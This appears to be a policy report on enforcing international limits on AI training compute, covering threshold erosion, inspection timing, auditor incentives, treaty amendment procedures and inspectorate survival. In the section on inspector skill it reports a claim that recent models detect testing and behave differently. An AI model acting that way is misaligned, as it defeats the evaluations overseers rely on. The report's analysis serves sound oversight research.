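Companies now put much more effort into reinforcement learning and other training after the first phase. A study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on later training of a smaller model. An inspector who ranked the two models by total FLOP would have put them in the wrong order. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts all later training and sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further work on existing models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which four set a size above which training would be illegal, and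 only the Scher draft puts a number on a ban for later training.

The four bans in the same comparison differ widely in their main limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At a g of 3, that thousandfold difference equals about six years of progress, so the strictest limit would be about as permissive in six years as the loosest is now.

Models also do more computation when people use them. A "reasoning" model works through a problem at length before it answers, and often does better when it runs longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the rules that rely on training compute and found none that attaches any duty to the computation a model does in use. Chip counts are also becoming a weaker guide to how much work models can do in use. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing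 capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

Extending the inspections to cover the use of models would be a much bigger job. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model needed a lot of computation to produce dangerous results, it would still have to run in large data centres, which inspectors would already be watching. If a few chips were enough, inspectors would have to watch almost every small cluster in the world. This is the main argument for preventing a dangerous model from being trained at all.

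Finally, developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Records from a single data centre then cover only part of the run, and inspectors have to add up the figures from every site. The draft treats separate groups of chips as one cluster if they work on the same task, and it limits their number, their memory and the speed of the connections between them. These limits will also go out of date. Barnett suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters if methods for distributing training improve, or asking internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for signs of such runs, but either step makes inspections more intrusive.

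### Less time to react

Inspections can also become too slow to catch a violation in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop developing stronger models, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. The gap in ability stays the same, but the time a follower would need to close it by working in secret falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years.

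As the time to react shrinks, monitoring has to become more thorough, which costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement once the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months into the pause, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

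These dates come from an imagined scenario with assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts. The model's monitoring cost also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which would bring the date forward. But the mechanism is convincing, and it applies to an agreement that, like the draft, lets chip factories keep working. An inspectorate that needs a month to confirm a violation may be fast enough in the first year but too slow by the third. Limiting chip production would delay this, at a high cost to the industry.

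### Do inspectors need to be as skilled as developers?

An IAEA inspector can weigh a cylinder and measure how enriched its uranium is without knowing how to design an enrichment plant, but judging what an AI model can do may take nearly as much skill as building it. Rost (2026) argues more generally, in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, that all oversight rests on the assumption that the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, and that this assumption gets weaker as the gap in ability widens.

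The claim about uranium is right for declared material but less true of the search for hidden work. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre about twice a year and measured the declared fuel correctly, while Iraqi scientists ran a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been separating uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had given up decades earlier. It took people who knew how such machines work to understand what the inspectors had found.

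How much expertise AI inspectors need depends on the task. Counting chips, reading electricity meters and re-running a logged job take training, but they don't require the ability to build a leading model. Other duties in the draft are much more demanding. For example, before a medium-sized run can start, inspectors have to read the training code and confirm that it uses only methods from an approved list. A new algorithm can look like a minor change to an old one, so the inspector needs to know the field about as well as the person who wrote the code.

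Testing a finished model falls in between. An examiner can check the solution to a hard problem without being able to find it, as long as somebody knows the right answer. But a test can prove only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. If the model fails, the examiner may have asked in the wrong way. Scher and colleagues expect that new ways of prompting could reveal abilities in old models. In the experiment Finke describes, members of the public succeeded where paid testers had failed.

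Hiring staff as skilled as the developer's would not fully solve this, because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do either. Rost adds that recent models detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and that full access to a model's parameters does not fix the problem.

The European Union has started to test models with a small staff. Its officials gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, and the unit responsible for evaluating them had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That may be enough to check companies' own tests, but hardly enough to repeat them for every large developer.

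A body that enforces a compute threshold can rely on counting computation alone for a year or two. After that it has to lower the threshold, and to know by how much, it must find out what models trained with a given amount of computation can now do. The draft provides for this by letting its technical body test the models that developers train within the limits. Even a body whose rule is only a number therefore needs someone on staff who is good at testing models.

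### Three ways to change a technical rule

Governments have long had to update technical limits without renegotiating the whole agreement. Three of their procedures are useful models for AI.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the timetable for a chemical it already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Any member can propose an adjustment, at least six months before the annual meeting. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The change takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the members. In March 2007 several governments proposed to phase out HCFCs, a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, about ten years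 earlier than planned. The members agreed that September, and the new timetable became binding in May 2008, fourteen months after the proposal.

Adding a new group of chemicals is much slower because it takes a full amendment. Small island states first proposed adding HFCs, the gases that replaced HCFCs, in 2009. The members adopted the amendment in 2016, and it took effect in 2019. It binds only the countries that ratify it.

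The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, were not on the lists when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding them. Under the convention's procedure for technical changes, a recommendation by the Executive Council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. The Council recommended the addition in January 2019, but Russia, which had made its own proposal, objected. The question then went to the annual conference of all members, which could have decided it by a two-thirds vote but accepted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The new lists took effect in June 2020.

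The delay did less harm than it might have, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. Using Novichok in Salisbury was already illegal. The lists only determine what members have to declare and what inspectors routinely check.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change this compute threshold by itself after consulting national experts. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. To block a change, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority. The Commission holds this power for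 five years at a time, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

| | Faster phase-out of HCFCs | Novichok agents | The AI Act's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who proposes** | Any member | Any member | The European Commission |
| **Who can block** | More than a third of the votes, or half of either group of countries | One member can force a vote; more than a third can then block it | The European Parliament or the Council |
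| **Time from proposal to effect** | 14 months | 20 months | Normally three to six months after the Commission decides; unused in the law's first two years |

If g is 3, a compute threshold weakens by a factor of 3.6 in fourteen months and 6.2 in twenty. If g is 10, the factors are 15 and 46. The two treaty procedures are quick for international law, but they would leave an AI limit badly out of date unless governments began each change before the previous one took effect.

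The EU's procedure for updating its compute threshold is the fastest on paper, but someone has to decide to use it. Although the EU amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, *Beyond Training* still lists the threshold at 10^25 FLOP that September. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the law has no formula or fixed date for adjusting the threshold.

The Commission also has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so more and more models exceed it, and Ansari cites a group of researchers who recommend raising it to 10^26. That makes sense if the purpose is to single out the few leading models, but better methods are a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger. The law eases the problem a little by also letting the Commission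 place a smaller model in the category on other grounds.

### Who should be able to move the threshold?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body led by a director-general proposes most technical changes, and any member of the governing council can veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general alone can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and any council member can block approval. Larger amendments need the council's consensus, and all the parties meet every three years to review how the agreement is working.

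Thirty days is quick enough for ordinary progress, which weakens the threshold by only about 10 per cent a month when g is 3. The emergency power is more useful after a sudden breakthrough. Three years is much too long to wait between reviews, since the threshold could weaken in that time by a factor of 27 when g is 3, or 1,000 when g is 10.

Any council member can veto a change to the agreement's limits. Scher and colleagues argue that this lets the agreement resist short-term pressure to relax them. The veto is also the agreement's weak point, because a fixed threshold becomes less restrictive over time. The United States or China could weaken the agreement by refusing every reduction, without ever arguing for a higher limit.

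There is still a serious case against giving a technical body more power. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public and achieve little. Uncertainty about g increases this risk. Under Ho's 80 per cent interval, the cut needed to offset two years of progress could be anywhere from a factor of 4 to 2,500. With a range that wide, an official can justify almost any number, and governments would find it hard to prove a mistake.

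New limits can also put an approved training run in violation partway through. The company would lose its investment, and a government might suspect that its rival had arranged the timing. Changing the limits is politically risky for the audit body too. A director-general who cut the threshold a hundredfold would invite the complaint that the United States makes about the WTO's appeal judges, that they exceed their authority, and the draft lets the council recall the director-general.

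An automatic schedule would reduce this discretion. The treaty could lower the cap by a factor of 3 every year unless the members voted to pause the reductions, so members could no longer loosen the limit by refusing to agree. But if progress under the cap were only 9 per cent a year, the reductions would soon forbid harmless work, and a single government could insist on keeping them.

A better arrangement would combine the two. The members would agree on a range, such as lowering the compute limit by a factor of 1.5 to 10 each year, and the technical body would choose a figure within it annually and publish the tests behind its choice. Runs already under way could finish under the old limit. A reduction within the range would stand unless two-thirds of the members voted against it or, on a council of two, both governments did. Any change outside the range would need the members' consent.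 Governments would know the worst case when they signed, though they might still bargain for a very narrow range.

The Montreal Protocol also shows the limits of such a procedure. Its members can quickly tighten the rules for chemicals already covered, but they needed ten years to bring HFCs under control. An AI agreement that covered only training would face the same delay if the danger moved from training models to running them. Negotiators could include the computation used to run models in the original text, with a limit too high to affect anyone at first, and the technical body could then lower it by the ordinary procedure. They could also copy the general ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft's first article does this by forbidding any party to develop superintelligence by any means, regardless of the thresholds.

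## Why do inspections become lenient even when access is open?

Violations can go unpunished even when inspectors have full access to a site. Some inspectors need the company they are checking to hire them again, so they report what it wants to hear. Others report honestly, but to governments that would rather not accuse anyone. In both cases the visits continue and the reports appear on time, so outsiders have little reason to suspect a problem.

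### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors who depend on their clients comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, took samples and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

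Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

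1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

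Late in the second year, engineers from the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of those plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

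The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants.

The fall in emissions is less certain than the improvement in honest reporting, because part of the measured fall comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they believe the extreme readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

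### Which change made the difference?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have tested each change in a group large enough to give a clear answer.

The changes probably also depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, a plant can choose a lenient one. If the regulator assigns auditors at random but nobody checks their work, a plant can bribe whichever auditor it gets. If checks are the only change, auditors known for leniency still attract clients.

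There is some indirect evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution under it fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more honest, although something else may have changed at the same time. At plants under the old rules, auditors also became more accurate after a surprise check.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules, and they reported more pollution under the new ones. The difference came from their incentives rather than their skill.

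One study of small and medium-sized factories in India cannot settle how AI auditors would behave, but the same problem has appeared elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

Gujarat's regulator could also penalize plants when auditors honestly reported violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest auditing would probably have had less effect if nobody had acted on the reports.

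### What can an AI audit promise?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an industry of private auditors for the leading AI companies and sets out eight principles for it. Auditors should cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. They should examine the whole company as well as its models, and say how much confidence their conclusions deserve. They need secure access to confidential material, independence and the freedom to choose their own methods. Their results should be clear to outsiders, and monitoring should continue between audits because a model can change within days.

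Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit provides. At AAL-1, an auditor examines one system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. This matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would monitor continuously and could rule out any serious deception by the company.

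An international limit on training runs would need something close to AAL-4, because its inspectors must assume that a government may be trying to deceive them. The lower levels are more useful for a broadly honest company that wants to be believed.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their independence by disclosing financial ties and observing cooling-off periods when moving to or from the industry. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Changing how auditors are paid may matter most, because Gujarat already had certification, rotation and penalties on paper, and its auditors still filed false reports while their clients chose and paid them.

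The Gujarat experiment would be harder to copy in AI, where few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. If only three auditors are qualified, choosing among them at random gives limited protection. Paying them from a central fund would help more, because an auditor paid directly by five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one dropped it for being too strict.

### The Illinois audit law

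In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual and begin in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text that the state Senate sent to the House), covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its rules for auditors are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the experiment:

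| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| **Who pays** | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer, but not according to the findings |
| **Who checks the auditor** | The regulator, with little real oversight | Independent engineers, at random | No one has this duty |

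The bill forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and requires the auditor to have experience with experts in frontier AI safety. It does not create a licence for auditors or a penalty for false reports. A developer cannot cut the fee after an unfavourable report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year, and auditors' hope of being rehired was part of the problem in Gujarat.

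The state would also struggle to check an auditor's judgment. Developers may require auditors to read documents on site without taking notes, and may remove trade secrets and security details from the report before officials see it. These restrictions address the fear of spying but leave less evidence for anyone trying to repeat the auditor's work.

Even an honest audit could approve weak safeguards, because the auditor checks the developer against a safety plan that the developer wrote. The bill's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. But the bill also bans false statements about compliance and protects employees who report violations, so an auditor who ignored a serious problem would risk being exposed by someone inside the company.

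*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah's legislators are considering how to prevent this conflict of interest if they make audits mandatory.

### Could Washington override it?

News reports up to early December 2026 show no federal lawsuit against the Illinois law, but the federal government has challenged a similar state law. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled.

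Congress could also override the Illinois audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would affect. The version summarized in July would have barred states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. By 19 November, the plan had changed to let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Two of the three speakers at the December debate that Keith covered doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

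The federal bill is stronger than the Illinois law in that it would require a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. This tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, and the verifier could demand their records at any time. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that developers in the next tier down would need only an auditor to certify that they follow their own plan. In both tiers, the developer would still hire the organisation that judges it.

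For now, the federal government relies on a voluntary accord with six AI companies that calls for independent external audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

### When the host can reject inspectors

An international inspectorate avoids the worst of this dependence because it chooses and pays its own staff. But the country under inspection may still influence who comes, as IAEA safeguards agreements let a country object to individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced ones for the country. A government that can do this repeatedly can remove the people most likely to notice a problem, and those who remain have a reason to avoid annoying it.

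An AI agreement could let each party reject a small fixed share of the inspectors, say 10 per cent, and draw each team at random from the rest. A second team could repeat a sample of the work. If each report has a 20 per cent chance of being rechecked, as in Gujarat, an inspector who signs ten false reports has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

The second team would need better records than the engineers in Gujarat did. Those engineers could return to the same chimney ten days later and expect similar smoke, but a data centre's chips may be running a different workload by then. The first team would have to preserve sealed copies of the logs and memory snapshots it used, so that the second could analyse the same evidence.

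### The inspection that no country has requested

Honest inspectors achieve little if governments are reluctant to send them to suspicious places. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none has done so in almost thirty years. These inspections are hard to block, because the OPCW's Executive Council has only 12 hours to stop one and needs a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members, to do so.

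The voting rule protects an inspection only after a government has requested it. That government has to accuse another by name, and may have to reveal how it obtained its information. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and the Council can consider making it pay for an abusive request. The accused country may also demand an inspection in return. If inspectors find something, all the other members benefit without having taken any of the risk, so each government has a reason to wait for another to go first.

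The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some members from cheating, but it does not fully explain the lack of requests, because governments with serious suspicions have chosen other ways to act on them. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain publicly blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken in England. It did not request an inspection of a Russian site, where the evidence might already have disappeared.

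Challenge inspections would also be too slow for many AI violations. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it onto the site. In those five days, the data centre in the earlier example, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, could complete about seventeen runs of 10^24 FLOP.

### Why the IAEA rarely uses its strongest power

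An inspectorate that can start an inspection itself, without one government having to accuse another, may still rarely do so. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection, including at places a country has never declared, if ordinary inspections and the country's explanations do not give it enough information, but it has done so only twice.

In 1992 Romania's new government invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to investigate secret plutonium work under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This was the agency's only such request to an unwilling country, and the crisis it set off gave later directors a reason for caution.

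That caution affected the agency's work in Syria. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and the United States said it had been a secret reactor. Syria allowed inspectors one visit in June 2008, then refused to let them return or see related sites. The agency did not ask for a special inspection. In 2011 it concluded from the evidence it had that the building was very likely a reactor. Its board then reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

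A request might have failed in Syria too, and the agency reached its main conclusion without one. But a director depends on member governments for money and political support, and knows that a refusal could make the agency look powerless. Giving an inspectorate the right to act first therefore removes only part of the reluctance to act.

### The inspectors who left Germany in 1927

Governments may also stop inspections after their inspectors have found violations. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or military aircraft. The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission began inspecting in 1920 and supervised the destruction of large quantities of weapons, but German officials obstructed its visits and soldiers hid arms.

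At first the Allies acted on the findings. After a general inspection in late 1924 uncovered many violations, they kept their troops in Cologne past the planned withdrawal date of January 1925 and sent Germany a long list of demands that June. But that autumn Germany agreed to respect its western borders. Britain in particular valued the new relationship more than the remaining demands, and the troops began to leave in December.

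On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian revealed secret military cooperation between Germany and the Soviet Union, where the German army was training pilots beyond the inspectors' reach. Nine days later the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission, and it left on 31 January 1927. The League of Nations kept the right to order new investigations in Germany by majority vote, but never used it.

The decision was understandable in 1927, because Germany's army was still far weaker than France's and Allied leaders hoped that reconciliation would keep the peace better than inspections. Germany's large-scale rearmament began only after Hitler took power in 1933. By then the Allies had no inspectors in Germany to document it, and restarting inspections would have required the kind of accusation they had avoided when Germany was weak.

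Governments in an AI agreement could face a similar choice. If inspectors reported a modest violation by China just before a trade deal, the US government might prefer to settle it quietly. Each such decision could be sensible, but operators would learn which violations they could get away with.

### Making strong inspections routine

Random inspections avoid much of this reluctance because they don't imply an accusation. American and Russian inspectors used their New START quotas almost in full, while members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never requested a challenge inspection. The New START treaty set the quotas, so neither government had to justify a visit. The OPCW also chooses many of the civilian chemical plants it inspects partly at random.

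Random visits are unlikely to catch a short AI violation in progress. If inspectors visit a data centre on 52 random days a year, they have a 14 per cent chance of being there during a one-day forbidden run. They would have to spend most of each visit checking records made since the previous visit, and would depend on monitoring equipment to prevent those records from being falsified.

An inspectorate can also use its stronger powers routinely. Under the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a nuclear site at short notice, and they typically use such rights more than a hundred times a year across all the countries that accept the protocol. An AI inspectorate could pick ten sites at random each year and inspect them with the full powers it would have at a suspected site. This would keep the staff in practice and make a later inspection of a suspected site look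 less like an accusation.

Governments will bargain harder to limit a power if they expect it to be used regularly, so the final text might allow less access than the Chemical Weapons Convention does on paper. Even so, a narrower right that inspectors use every month is probably worth more than a broad one that nobody dares to use.

Publishing the findings makes it harder for governments to suppress them. If the inspectorate must publish the same facts about every party, such as refused visits, late declarations and unexplained chip-hours, on a fixed date, the director does not have to decide whether to embarrass a powerful member. Companies would need to agree in advance which figures are too sensitive to publish. But governments can still overlook violations that have become public. The Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors from Germany days after a newspaper exposed the country's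 secret military training.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

An automatic trigger, proposed by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, would go further by starting an inspection whenever monitoring data cross a set threshold, without anyone having to make an accusation. A data centre might cross it by using far more power than its declared jobs require or by leaving too many chip-hours unexplained.

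The difficulty is that honest data centres also behave oddly. A sensor may fail, or a new product may bring a sudden rush of customers. If violations are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is:

(d × v) ÷ (d × v + f × n)

Here v is the number of violations in a year, d is the share of them that the system detects, n is the number of weekly readings from honest sites, and f is the share of those readings that set off an alarm. Suppose an inspectorate monitors 1,000 sites, which gives about 52,000 readings a year, and one site breaks the rules in one week. A less sensitive alarm would disturb fewer honest operators but miss more violations, perhaps as follows:

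| Honest readings that set off an alarm | Chance of detecting the violation | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 520 | 0.2 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 60 per cent | 52 | 1.1 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 30 per cent | 5 | 5.5 per cent |

The detection rates are assumptions, but any real system would face the same trade-off. If each visit costs $50,000, the most sensitive setting wastes $26 million a year, more than a tenth of what the IAEA spends on safeguards. Each visit also exposes some of the operator's secrets. After hundreds of false alarms, inspectors may start to treat the next one as a formality, which would make inspections lenient again.

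The inspectorate could ask for records first and send a team only if the records did not explain the alarm. If this cleared up 95 per cent of the false alarms at the most sensitive setting, only 26 a year would lead to a visit. Alongside 500 random visits, these would be about one visit in twenty, so people would learn very little about a site from the arrival of inspectors. The operator should get only a few hours to reply, because a longer delay would give a cheat time to alter the records.

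Operators would also learn to stay just below the threshold, much as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just below the pollution limit. The inspectorate could keep the exact threshold secret and vary it at random. Governments might then suspect the inspectorate of singling out their companies, so a small group of experts from several countries would need to confirm that it applied the same rule to everyone.

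The parties must also have no way to switch the trigger off for a particular site. Otherwise a government could protect an ally by calling an alarm a technical fault, and the other parties would have to accuse that government of a cover-up to get the inspection reinstated. Changes to the trigger should apply to all sites and only to future readings.

A trigger that starts an inspection does not make governments respond to what the inspectors find. An agreement could make the first penalty automatic too, for instance by stopping chip deliveries to an operator until it explains the missing chip-hours. A false alarm would then harm an innocent company far more than a wasted visit would, so the penalty should apply only after inspectors have confirmed the discrepancy on site.

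## Which inspection bodies have lasted, and what kept them going?

Argentina and Brazil have run a joint nuclear inspectorate since 1991, and it carried out 119 inspections in 2025. Such bodies rarely make the news, so the failures in Iraq, Syria and Ukraine may give too gloomy a picture. Political scientists have measured how long international organisations of all kinds survive, and their figures are a starting point for judging how long inspectorates last.

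### How often international organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) followed 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist. The study included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. It counted an organisation as dead if its members dissolved, merged or replaced it, if its treaty expired, or if it showed no activity for ten years.

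The 218 defunct organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and half lasted no more than twenty. But 101 of them had merged with another organisation or had a formal successor. About 110, a fifth of all those founded, ended without anyone formally taking over their work.

In any given year, security organisations were about 1.8 times as likely as economic ones to end without a successor, while technical and scientific ones were about half as likely. Larger organisations were also less likely to end this way, with ten extra members associated with a 27 per cent lower yearly risk. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that the causation may partly run the other way, because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them.

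An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52 per cent as alive, 38 per cent as "zombies" and 10 per cent as dead. A zombie still held meetings, but its members traded less with each other than their size and distance would predict. Gray argues that organisations stay alive when they attract good staff and let them act independently. Trade is a rough measure because it depends on much besides the organisation. It also misses organisations that took on other work, such as the Economic Community of West African States, which took up peacekeeping.

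*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) tested which features are associated with survival in a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. Of these, 36 had died outright, 16 had been replaced and 9 had merged with another organisation. The clearest result was that, since 1945, organisations with more than 50 permanent employees have had about a ninth of the yearly risk of death that smaller ones had. Only four large organisations in the sample had died, one of them the League of Nations.

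Clauses that let members withdraw from or amend the treaty made no measurable difference to survival. This is weak evidence against such clauses, because about three-quarters of the treaties had them, which left few without them for comparison. Bodies with majority voting were more likely than others to end in their first years and less likely to end later.

A large staff may help an organisation survive by finding compromises and lobbying for money, but governments may also give more staff to the organisations they most want to keep. Debre and Dijkstra do not try to settle this. They also found no clear effect from wars between members or falling national incomes, whereas Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, treats outside shocks as much more important. All three researchers agree that big organisations seldom die. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The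 Death of Major International Organizations*, count only 21 such deaths in two centuries.

### Why inspectorates may not fit the averages

Both survival studies leave out most of the inspection bodies that have failed. They count only organisations with at least three members, which excludes bilateral arrangements such as New START. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also excludes organisations created by other organisations, such as UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the team that investigated chemical attacks in Syria.

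A rough count suggests that inspection arrangements tend to end sooner than other international organisations. Nine that have ended lasted about nine and a half years on average, against 23 for the defunct organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data. The nine are the Allied commission in Germany, UNSCOM, UNMOVIC, the INF, START and New START inspections, the Syria investigators, the UN panel on North Korea and the OSCE monitors in Ukraine. They are not a random sample, and governments meant some of them to be temporary.

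Inspectorates also fit the studies' categories badly. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts disarmament organisations under security, the group with the highest risk, but inspectors spend most of their time on measurements and records, which is work associated with low risk. None of the studies reports separate results for inspectorates, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

The biggest problem with these studies is that they measure whether an organisation exists, and an inspectorate can exist without being able to inspect. By that measure, the IAEA counts as alive throughout its exclusion from Iran's enrichment plants. Gray's test of output doesn't work for inspectorates either. A trade organisation has plainly failed if its members don't trade, but an inspectorate that finds no violations may be deterring them, missing them or visiting countries that never planned any.

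### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) checks that neither Brazil nor Argentina diverts nuclear material to weapons. Both had run secret nuclear programmes under military governments, and both could enrich uranium. The two countries signed the agreement that created ABACC in July 1991, after their civilian presidents had spent several years opening the programmes to each other.

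ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro, made up of six Argentine officers, six Brazilian officers and eleven support staff. The two countries swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year. The inspectors are employees of the two nuclear industries whom ABACC calls in for particular missions, and they inspect plants in each other's countries. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), 55 of the 100 people on its list took part that year, and they spent about ten days each on inspections.

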